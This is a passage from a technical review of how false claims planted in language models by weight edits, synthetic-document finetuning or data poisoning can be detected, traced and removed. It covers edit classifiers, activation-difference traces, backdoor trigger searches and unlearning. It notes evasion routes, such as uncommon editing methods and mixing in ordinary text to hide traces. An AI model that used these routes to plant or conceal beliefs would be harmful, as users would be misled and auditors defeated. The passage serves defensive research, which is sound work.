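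An investigator therefore has to look for the claim itself. Which methods they can use depends on whether they suspect a particular claim, have a copy of the model from before the change, have only the altered weights, or can only read the model's answers. Most of the experiments injected facts about people, places and organisations, so applying their results to a claim about bracelets and migraines is an inference.

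### When the investigator suspects a claim

Asking about copper bracelets will show whether the model makes the claim, but not whether somebody edited the weights to add it. This matters for the repair because someone who made one edit may have made others, while a rumour learned from the training text is a reason to check the corpus.

Editing tends to leave a model unusually confident in the new fact, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses this side effect to detect edits. The researchers edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. In the last two methods, a second network proposes the weight changes. They edited 1,000 facts in each setting, one at a time with ROME and MEND and all at once with MEMIT and MALMEN, and kept the edits that still held when the prompt was paraphrased. For each fact, they recorded the activations at the prompt's last token and the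 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, then trained a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The table shows the classifier's F1 score for GPT-J on two collections of facts. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged facts that were edits) with recall (the share of edits that the classifier flagged), and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Editing method | F1 on zsRE | F1 on CounterFact |
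|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% |
| No editing (control) | 48.0% | 46.2% |

ROME's edits are the easiest to distinguish from unedited facts. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, so the contrast is smaller. Giving the classifier activations as well as probabilities didn't always help. For MEND edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, it lowered F1 from 73.0% to 53.6%.

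An investigator will rarely have known edits to train the classifier on, but can make some. The researchers edited a public base model, trained the classifier on those edits and applied it to edits in an instruction-tuned version of the same model. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, F1 was 95%, compared with 96.6% when training and test edits came from the same model. F1 fell further when they trained the classifier on one collection of facts and tested it on the other. ROME's scores were between 83% and 91%, while MALMEN's fell to 26% and 7% when the test facts came from CounterFact.

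The classifier's two larger gaps are that the investigator has to know which editing method the attacker used, and that the researchers left out claims learned by finetuning, which would include anything implanted by SDF. Mao and colleagues tested a similar classifier on malicious edits to GPT-2 XL. It was highly accurate on ROME and MEMIT, but it needed separate training for each method and generalised poorly to methods it wasn't trained on, so an attacker could evade it by choosing a less common one.

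Overconfidence might be easier to spot in a causal claim. After "copper bracelets cause", an unedited model should spread its probability over "stains", "rashes" and other endings. A model that puts nearly all of it on "migraines" looks suspicious. But a model trained on thousands of identical posts repeating the rumour might be just as confident. The classifier also can't distinguish a malicious edit from a correction, so it would also flag a model that somebody had repaired with ROME.

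### When the original model is available

If the change was a ROME edit, subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves a rank-one matrix in a single layer, and copying that layer's old matrix back undoes the edit. Finetuning changes weights in many places at once, so the weight difference is harder to interpret, and comparing the two models' activations is more informative.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they computed

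δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

where h is the activation vector in the middle layer. One might expect these differences to cancel out over unrelated texts, but they don't. The finetuned model's activations lean slightly towards the subject of its finetuning, even on the opening words of a random web page.

The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning. Second, they added a multiple of δ to the finetuned model's activations while it wrote. When they did this to a model that had learned false baking advice by SDF and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote something like a baking manual.

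To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts through SDF, and the other 13 had learned to give bad advice, express a love of cats or hide a word in a guessing game. A second language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For a false fact, identifying the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required specific details.

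| What the agent could use | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The abstract's claim that the agent is over 30 times better at identifying specific details with activation differences comes from the last column. The ratio is so large mainly because the agent almost never succeeded without them. Even with them, it missed most of the detail in about 70% of the models. For the baking model, it reported technical cooking instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms, which scored 3. In the bracelet case, an investigator might learn that someone had finetuned the model on jewellery and headaches, and would then have to prompt the model about them to find the injected claim.

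An investigator who downloads a suspicious assistant could compare it with the public base model instead of the exact model from before the finetuning. Minder and colleagues compared finetuned assistants with base models, which have had no assistant training, using five false facts in each of two models. The agent's grades didn't differ significantly from its grades when it had the exact pre-finetuning model.

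Minder and colleagues suspect that δ is a form of overfitting. All the finetuning documents deal with one subject, so a model can predict them better by expecting that subject everywhere. They tested this by replacing only the part of each activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_finetuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps the component along δ and discards the rest. After this replacement, all three models tested were worse at predicting the finetuning documents. Two of them, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, also became better at predicting ordinary text, which would be expected if δ were a bias learned from narrow training data. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing almost any direction had a similar effect on it.

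This explanation suggests that varying the training data is an easy way to hide the trace. When the researchers added one ordinary web page for every ten synthetic documents, the trace became much weaker. When they used equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade was no longer above 2 for any model. Mixing made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models.

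Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers to implant deep beliefs in their main experiments, for reasons unrelated to hiding anything. Activation differences are therefore most useful against a careless attacker. They are even less likely to reveal a claim that a model picked up from a few posts in a large and varied corpus. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad finetuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

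### When only the altered weights are available

#### Naming the inserted object

Someone who downloads an edited model may not have the original weights or know which fact was changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* addresses this situation. Its tracing method, EditScope, recovers the object of the edited triple, which would be "migraines" in the bracelet case.

To create training data, the investigator first makes 600 edits to copies of the same model and saves each edited weight matrix with the object that the edit inserted. For each pair, the investigator puts the matrix into the model, feeds in the same five placeholder tokens each time, and adjusts the other weights in one layer until the model outputs the inserted object. After training on all the pairs, the investigator puts in the suspicious matrix and reads the model's output.

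For ROME edits, EditScope correctly identified the inserted object in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. For a revised version of ROME, the lowest figure was 88.5%. Accuracy fell by at most about seven points on kinds of relation absent from the training edits. The researchers think the method works because ROME makes the inserted object far too probable, which is also how a classifier can detect the edits.

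Results for other editing methods fit this explanation. EditScope identified over 99% of the objects that MEND inserted. For MEMIT, it identified 91% in Qwen2.5 7B but 66% in Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit, it identified only 2–3%, which the researchers attribute to AlphaEdit avoiding such overconfidence.

The investigator also has to find the edited matrix. This is easy in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, because more than 80% of the rows in a ROME update point in the same direction. Adding the update makes the rows of the edited matrix much more similar to each other, in one case by a factor of more than 175. In Llama 3 8B, the rows of the update split about evenly between two opposite directions, so this increase in similarity disappears.

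The relation is harder to recover than the object. A simple classifier choosing between two relations was right 92–99% of the time, depending on the model. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 3% for guessing. The experiments did not include the relation "causes".

Knowing the object narrows the search, but ROME changes a fact in only one direction, so asking an edited model what causes migraines might not bring up bracelets. The investigator would do better to have the model complete "X causes" for a long list of possible causes and look for one that gives "migraines" an unusually high probability.

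#### Reversing the edit

The same paper shows how to undo an edit without knowing what it was. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ are in descending order, so the first piece has the largest effect. A ROME edit adds a single rank-one matrix, so a large edit may show up as the first piece or close to it. The investigator deletes the first few pieces and keeps the rest.

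A diagonal matrix shows when this works, because its singular values are the sizes of its diagonal entries. Suppose the original matrix is diag(2, 1, 0), where the 2 and the 1 stand for genuine knowledge and the third place is empty. An attacker adds 10 to the third place, which gives diag(2, 1, 10). The edit is now the largest singular value, and deleting it restores diag(2, 1, 0) exactly.

If the attacker adds only 1.5, the matrix becomes diag(2, 1, 1.5), and the largest value is now the 2. Deleting it removes genuine knowledge and keeps the edit, leaving diag(0, 1, 1.5). Deleting the two largest values removes the edit but also the 2.

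In an intermediate case, the attacker adds 10 to the second diagonal entry, which is already 1, and the result is diag(2, 11, 0). Deleting the 11 removes both the edit and the original 1, so the model gives neither the inserted answer nor the original one.

The researchers tested the method on 310 ROME edits in each model, scoring whether the next token matched that of the original model.

| Model | Original answer restored, one piece deleted | Original answer restored, best result | Inserted answer remaining at the best result |
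|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11 deleted) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14 deleted) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15 deleted) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (12 deleted) | 26.1% |

GPT-2 XL resembles the first diagonal example. Its largest piece was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces, so deleting just one had little effect.

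In all four models, the method removed the inserted answer more often than it restored the original. With GPT-J, about 18% of prompts ended with a third answer. Some third answers were harmless, such as "footballer" in place of "soccer player", but others were new errors. For example, Llama 3 8B originally gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship. An edit changed the answer to Belgium, and the reversal then changed it to the United States.

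An investigator wouldn't know the best number of pieces to delete, since finding it requires the original answers. For ROME this hardly matters, because deleting 15 pieces from every model gives results within about 1.3 points of the best. After this deletion, Llama 3 8B also did about as well on six language and knowledge tests as it had just after the edit. A comparison with the unedited model would have been more reassuring.

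Subtler edits are harder to reverse. For AlphaEdit, the best result in GPT-2 XL was 81%, after the researchers deleted 475 of the 1,600 pieces in each edited matrix. In Llama 3 8B it was 64%, after they deleted 2,162 of 4,096, over half of each matrix. They tested general ability only with 15 pieces deleted. For MEMIT, the best results were 55% in Qwen2.5 7B and 75% in Mistral 7B.

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic and say that weight edits are difficult to revert without the original model. But their reversal experiments were on claims placed in the prompt, so their results don't contradict those for ROME.

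If deleting a few pieces brings back the original answer, the original association was still in the weights and the edit was only overriding it. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in others. So if an editor used ROME to correct "copper bracelets cause migraines" to "copper bracelets cause stains", anyone with the weights could probably recover "migraines" without any training and without knowing what the edit was about. The experiments replaced answers that the models already gave with false ones, so this hasn't been shown for a correction, but the arithmetic is the same whether an edit inserts a false claim or corrects one.

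### Screening for triggers

Much of the work on tampered models concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests unless the prompt includes "pls". In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could find the triggers. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

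The simplest search worked best. It took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, inserted each one into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, but they did find other strings that broke the model's safeguards.

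These results somewhat overstate how well the search works, because the real trigger was always on the list and the researchers inserted each candidate at the position used in training. The ranking was also of little use when many random tokens caused the bad behaviour, as 97% of them did in one Qwen3 4B model.

An injected claim can work without a trigger. The bracelet model gives its false answer to anyone who brings up bracelets and headaches, however they word it. In the closest case in the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues trained a group of models to be negative about one public figure whenever he came up. The strongest attack of this kind succeeded in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a search over tokens can't find it unless the defender already suspects who the target is.

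A false causal claim is even harder to screen for, because the search has to score each answer. A scorer can detect a dangerous instruction or a hostile tone without any information about the attack, but to detect a false cause it needs accurate information about that cause. Someone who knew to score answers about bracelets and migraines could ask the model about them directly, without a search.

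Hughes and colleagues trained models with a backdoor triggered by various names for Joe Biden. In Llama 3.1 8B, references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of cases. If injected claims spread in the same way, an investigator who asks about copper rings or magnetic wristbands might find the claim about bracelets by chance.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by up to about 10% in some of the models with backdoors, while scores on three other benchmarks stayed almost the same. But backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed the model's tone raised it. The comparison also used a clean model with matching training, which the defender in this scenario doesn't have.

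### Asking a frontier model to read the weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released that September, could identify what a small network did from its raw weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated some of the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute over three days and added a test of tampered language models.

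GPT-6 Astra received the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models as plain text. It was told that one was poisoned and asked which. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. GPT-6 Astra could read and write files but couldn't run any code.

| Comparison | Correct choices by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
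| Clean model and one poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless and malicious persona adapters | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter and one with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

The adapters are small sets of extra weights that the researchers trained for an 800-million-parameter Qwen model. The harmless personas either explained things as if to a child or were gloomy, and the malicious ones either lied or ran a scam. The second result, 7 out of 10, is weak because guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 only about 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't really, because all 32 used the same four adapters.

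GPT-6 Astra never found the keyword or described what the poison did. Its correct choices rested on indirect evidence. In the model poisoned throughout training, some rare tokens had clearly been trained, while in the clean model they still looked untrained. GPT-6 Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. In the model poisoned after training, it mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

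An injected claim would leave less evidence. There would be no suspicious tokens, because "copper", "bracelets" and "migraines" are ordinary words that a clean model has also trained on. GPT-6 Astra also did little better than guessing in the second comparison, where the extra training was closest to how someone would implant a claim by SDF. A real investigator would have a harder task than choosing between two models, because they would usually have only one and wouldn't know whether anything was wrong with it.

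The result may improve quickly. Models from late 2025 could hardly read weights at all, and Goworek and colleagues expect a model with programming tools to do better. Such a model could run EditScope or a singular value decomposition itself.

### When only the outputs are available

People who use a model through a company's interface can't inspect its weights or activations. They may not see the whole prompt either, since the company or an attacker can add text to it. A false claim could come from this hidden text even if the model itself is sound.

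Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tried to detect such claims from the ten highest next-token probabilities, which some companies provide. A simple classifier reached an F1 of 86% for GPT-2 XL and 83% for GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. However, the prompts with a false claim contained worked examples as well as the question, while the others contained only the question. The classifier could therefore have been detecting the extra context, in which case it might also flag prompts to which a company has added a correct reference text.

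The original answer often survives near the top of the list. In GPT-J, the model's original first choice was still among its ten most probable tokens in more than 60% of cases. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained special tokens that make a model ignore the text before them. If P_question is the model's prediction from the question alone, training minimises

KL( P_claim+token+question ‖ P_question ) + KL( P_token+question ‖ P_question )

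The first term cancels the false claim, and the second keeps the token from changing anything when there is no such claim. The best tokens restored the original answer in more than 80% of cases. Training the tokens requires access to the model, so this is a tool for the company rather than the user. Mao and colleagues also tried to reverse claims in the prompt, but recovery was partial and depended heavily on the wording.

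Someone who can see only a model's outputs can still check for a false claim in its weights by comparing its answers with an outside source. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, did this with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. They first showed that replacing only 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors, though those models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

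Their screening method checks the relationships in a model's answer against those in the graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged items was not harmful. False alarms would make up a larger share of flagged items in ordinary use, where harmful answers are presumably much rarer than in a test. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checks of this kind as one of several safeguards, because benchmark scores alone can't show that a medical model is safe.

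Of these methods, screening against a graph is the best suited to causal claims. It works whether the claim came from an edit, SDF or an ordinary rumour, and the investigator doesn't need to suspect the claim in advance. However, the results depend on what the graph covers. A medical graph may well record that a drug causes a side effect, but it is unlikely to have an entry for copper bracelets. If the screen flags every relationship missing from the graph, it will flag many true statements about uncommon subjects, but if it ignores missing relationships, it will miss the bracelet claim.

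A larger graph wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a screen built on CauseNet would pass the claim that vaccination causes autism. Triples also leave out the size of an effect, so a screen could pass "this drug causes liver damage" in an answer that greatly exaggerates the risk.

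## Removing a claim by further training

A developer who has found a false claim can also correct it by training the model further, without choosing which weights to edit. The two main options are unlearning and ordinary finetuning on a true account of the subject. Researchers designed most unlearning methods for private or copyrighted text, where nobody needs a replacement answer. But users will still ask what causes their migraines after a model has unlearned a false cause, so the developer needs to replace the false claim with a true one.

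The most relevant experiments use claims from scientific papers, and some of those claims are causal. The other evidence concerns images, document summaries and invented authors, so applying it to causal claims is an inference.

### The unlearning objective

Researchers usually define the goal as the model that training without certain documents would have produced. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this untraining. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the effect of everything in the training data that expresses a concept, including documents that nobody has listed.

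Suppose a developer lists 50 posts claiming that copper bracelets cause migraines, but the corpus contains another 450. Perfect untraining would produce a model trained on the same corpus without the 50 listed posts, and it would probably still repeat the claim. Untraining the listed documents is enough to remove a claim only if little else in the corpus supports it. Triantafillou and colleagues give an example of such a case, a photo of a cat labelled "chair". A model reproduces that label only if it trained on that photo.

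Neither definition requires the model's answers to be true after the claim is removed. A model trained on no text about copper bracelets might still output that they cause headaches.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, write the training objective as a forget term plus a weighted retain term:

E_forget[ log p(a | q) ] + λ E_retain[ −log p(a | q) ]

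Here p(a | q) is the probability the model gives to answer a after question q, and E is an average over a set of questions. Training minimises the sum of the forget term, which falls as the unwanted answers become less probable, and the retain term, which falls as the answers worth keeping become more probable. The number λ is the weight on the retain term.

With λ = 0, this is gradient ascent. Ordinary training moves the weights θ downhill on the prediction loss L, and gradient ascent moves them uphill on the text to be forgotten. Gradient difference does both at once, with a learning rate η and weights w for the two parts:

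θ_new = θ + η w_forget ∇L_forget − η w_retain ∇L_retain

For the bracelet claim, the retain set should include true statements that use the same words, such as "copper stains skin" and "people buy copper bracelets for headaches." For the ice cream claim, it should include statements that ice cream and drownings are correlated. Otherwise, a forget term that makes "drownings" less probable after "ice cream causes" could also make the word less probable in a true sentence about hot weeks.

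### Why negative preference optimisation is gentler

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because an answer's log probability has no lower limit. Reducing the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the forget term as much as reducing it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore keeps pushing at full strength against answers the model has already stopped giving, which damages the model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability quickly drops to zero and it writes gibberish.

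Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model. If r is the current probability divided by the original one, the loss for each answer is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The original probability is fixed, so the gradient of log r is the same as the gradient of log p. Differentiating the loss then gives

2r^β / (1 + r^β) × ∇ log p

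This is the gradient from gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the model forgets. At the start r = 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods have the same gradient. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.67 when the probability has halved, 0.18 when it is a tenth of the original, and about 0.02 when it is a hundredth (r = 0.01).

NPO is gentler when β is larger. At r = 0.01, the push is still 40% with β = 0.3, the value Paul and colleagues used, and 77% with β = 0.1, another common choice. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also proved, for a simple classifier, that the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

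Researchers tested the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on all 200, made it unlearn some of them, and compared it with a model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the comparison model at the sixth step and then got much worse. When it had to forget 10%, only negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain term kept most of the model's general ability while making it indistinguishable from the comparison model in a statistical test.

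The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the content. The unlearned model wrote fluent sentences about the forgotten authors, but with the wrong details.

That is a good result for an invented author, since a model that had never read about the author would also have to guess. For a false causal claim, it could mean replacing "copper bracelets cause migraines" with "copper bracelets cause insomnia". *CURaTE* (2026) notes that a model unlearning a common misconception can move away from one false answer by giving another. The paper's test therefore measures how closely the model's answers resemble refusals such as "I don't know".

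Pushing a model away from a wrong answer works if only one other answer is possible. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) applied a method of this kind in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. It corrected errors well on medical scans with two possible labels, but less well on images with ten or a hundred. A true-or-false question about the bracelet claim also has two possible answers, but "What causes migraines?" has many wrong ones, so a model pushed away from one could give another.

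### Testing whether the claim itself is gone

Paul and colleagues built the SciUnlearn benchmark, published in August 2026, to test whether unlearning removes a claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. They took papers from Dolma, a public corpus used to train the OLMo models, and had GPT-5 extract the main claims. The benchmark contains 170 claims from computer science papers, 127 from medical papers and 141 from papers that journals later retracted.

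One of the computer science claims is that finetuning a multilingual text encoder on English job titles improves its ranking of job skills in English and worsens it in other languages. This claim is causal because it states the effect of an intervention. The results don't separate causal claims from other claims.

GPT-5 wrote eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion and reason. In the last format, the model judges whether an assertion and a reason are true and whether the reason explains the assertion. After discarding questions that OLMo couldn't answer reliably, the researchers divided the rest into two sets that covered the same claims but shared no questions. They could then train a model to forget one set and test it on the other. Two retain sets covered claims from papers that the original papers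 cited and background details from the original papers.

The table shows the scores of OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B, both trained as assistants, before and after unlearning on question set 1. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers finetuned all the weights for the medical claims and used LoRA for the others.

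| Model and claims | Method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions, same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| OLMo, computer science | NPO with retain term | 94.2 → 81.5 | 89.2 → 89.6 | 58.8 → 58.3 |
| OLMo, medical | Gradient difference | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 | 58.8 → 57.2 |
| OLMo, retracted | Gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
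| Llama, computer science | Gradient difference | 93.7 → 74.1 | 77.6 → 80.0 | 64.7 → 63.0 |
| Llama, medical | NPO with retain term | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama, retracted | NPO with retain term | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

With gradient difference, OLMo lost 36 percentage points on the computer science questions it trained on and only one point on the other questions about the same claims. On the true-or-false questions, it got 68 of 101 wrong in the trained set and none of 101 wrong in the other. OLMo seems to have learned to give the opposite answer to particular sentences rather than to have forgotten the claims, since a model that had forgotten them would get about half wrong in both sets.

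Finer measurements showed a small effect on the other questions. OLMo's loss on the expected answers rose by an average of 2.89 for the trained questions and 0.57 for the rest. Unlearning also made the expected answers to 50 open-ended questions less probable, so its effect extended beyond the four formats.

In the two Llama runs with NPO, performance fell sharply on both sets of questions, as it should when a claim is removed. But MMLU also fell, by 17 points in one run and 14 in the other, so the model had lost a good deal of unrelated knowledge. It scored 12.8% on the other questions about retracted papers, which is too low for a model that simply doesn't know the answers, since guessing would get a quarter of multiple-choice questions and half of true-or-false questions right. In the medical run, scores on the retain sets rose, probably because the retain term had trained the model on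 those questions, so a developer who checked only those sets would have seen no damage. Without the retain term, NPO reduced OLMo's MMLU score from 58.8% to 39.4% after unlearning on one set of computer science questions and to 27.7% after unlearning on the other, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

One run came closer to the goal. Unlearning set 2 of the retracted claims with gradient difference lowered OLMo's score from 84.6% to 44.1% on that set and from 87.9% to 54.9% on set 1, while MMLU fell by less than three points. But its score on claims from cited papers fell by 19 points, so some of the apparent transfer to set 1 was probably damage to related knowledge.

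Unlearning also made OLMo worse at judging explanations. After unlearning the computer science claims with gradient difference, it got 94 of 152 assertion-and-reason questions wrong in the set testing background details it was supposed to keep. Before unlearning, it got only about 69 of all 418 questions in that set wrong. It often judged the assertion and the reason correctly but failed to see that one explained the other. This is worrying for anyone correcting a causal claim, because a model needs the same kind of judgement to tell a real cause from a coincidence.

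Papers with fewer citations were more likely to lose accuracy on both question sets. Paul and colleagues suggest that a widely cited claim is harder to remove because many other texts repeat it. By this reasoning, an obscure rumour about bracelets would be easier to remove than a famous misconception. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because they counted any paper with an error in both sets, so papers with more questions had more chances to be counted.

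Most of the computer science and medical claims are presumably true. False claims might be easier to remove than true ones, as with knowledge editing, but gradient difference gave much the same pattern on set 1 of the retracted claims.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, found similar results in older models when they tested 13 unlearning methods on Phi 1.3B and Llama 2 7B. The methods mostly removed the exact wording used in the unlearning training, but the models could still recall paraphrased answers and kept target facts in their middle layers. The tests also included reversed questions, which for a false cause would ask what causes migraines, and questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, which would ask what a migraine patient should stop wearing.

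Their own method, PerMU, adds noise to the subject's tokens, as causal tracing does, and records how the predictions change. It then trains the model towards the predictions that the noise makes more likely and away from the original ones. In their tests, this improved forgetting on related questions, but a prediction made without recognising "copper bracelets" still isn't a true account of what the bracelets do.

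### When developers find only some of the false text

A developer will rarely find every document that spread a false claim. Goel and colleagues call the resulting problem corrective unlearning, in which the aim is to undo the harm from all of the bad data after finding only part of it. The key quantity is the identified fraction:

γ = number of bad examples found / total number of bad examples

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that existing methods get rapidly worse when γ is below 0.8.

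Goel and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a small white patch to 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave those images the wrong label. The classifier learned to give that label to any image with the patch. If the developer had found fewer than 80% of the altered images, removing those and retraining from scratch made no difference. Even 100 remaining images were enough to teach the classifier the error again.

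Retraining from scratch is normally the standard that unlearning methods using less compute try to match. But if the developer has identified only part of the bad data (γ < 1), retraining still includes the rest, so a method that matched it perfectly would also reproduce the error. The retain set in gradient difference or NPO has the same weakness if it comes from the original corpus.

The number of remaining documents may matter as much as the fraction. If a corpus contains 10,000 documents that assume bracelets cause migraines, finding 80% of them misses 2,000. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 documents were enough to implant some claims, though those documents made up half of the training text.

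Some methods can work with a much smaller γ. Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter far more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the patch error with γ at only 0.1, but reduced accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points. It failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. A few weights were unusually important for the patch, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. A false causal claim learned from varied text probably resembles that confusion more than the patch, because no single feature marks every text that contains the claim.

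Newatia and colleagues also got good results on images with γ = 0.1. Their method, Reload, relies on the fact that the total loss is a sum over examples, so

∇L(forget set) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(retain set)

A developer who saved the overall gradient at the end of training can therefore work out the gradient for the forget set without keeping the set. Reload takes one step up this gradient, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to the forgotten data and finetunes the model on the remaining data. In language models, Reload worked for forgetting 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, but at 5% and 10% it damaged the models' other abilities. Newatia and colleagues did not test Reload on partly identified false claims in language models.

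If the original training data is unavailable, *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that uses a small set of new examples with the same kind of error. It builds on task arithmetic, which finetunes a copy of a model on a task and treats the change in weights as a direction that can be added or subtracted. For the bracelet rumour, a developer could write new posts that repeat it, finetune a copy of the model on them and subtract some of the resulting change from the original model. The method nearly eliminated backdoor triggers and recovered much of the performance lost to wrong labels, but both problems differ from a false claim in ordinary text.

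### Finding and reversing the harmful examples

Influence functions offer a way to raise γ. They estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the influence score is large, whether positive or negative, the training example strongly affects the answer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) can trace poisoned training data from a single affected test example. The developer then retrains the model without the data it identifies.

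*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, June 2026) combines influence scores with gradient ascent to repair models that summarise documents. In the most relevant of the paper's four attacks, a language model changed one name, date or number in each poisoned summary. Thota and Nilizadeh finetuned nine models on data that included such summaries. To find the poisoned examples, they used an approximation that avoids inverting H, kept the 20% of training examples with the largest influence on a clean validation set, and flagged those whose summaries didn't match their source documents.

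To reverse the effect, they ran at most 50 steps of gradient ascent on the flagged examples, at a low learning rate. They checked the model every ten steps and restored the previous version if the quality of its summaries fell below 95% of its original level. These limits avoid the collapse that Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw.

When 10% of the data was poisoned, unlearning removed the false behaviour in 85.6% of the factual cases and hardly affected the quality of clean summaries. Poisoning had also made the models copy more sentences from their sources, and unlearning largely reversed that.

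Exact retraining did better, with 100% recovery in 18 minutes. The influence method took 14 minutes to find the examples and another 14 to unlearn them. Retraining on cleaned data is therefore the better repair when a developer has the model from before finetuning and the finetuning set is small. Influence-based unlearning becomes more attractive for larger models. For these, Thota and Nilizadeh report about three hours to calculate influence once, then eight minutes for each round of unlearning, compared with several hours for every retraining.

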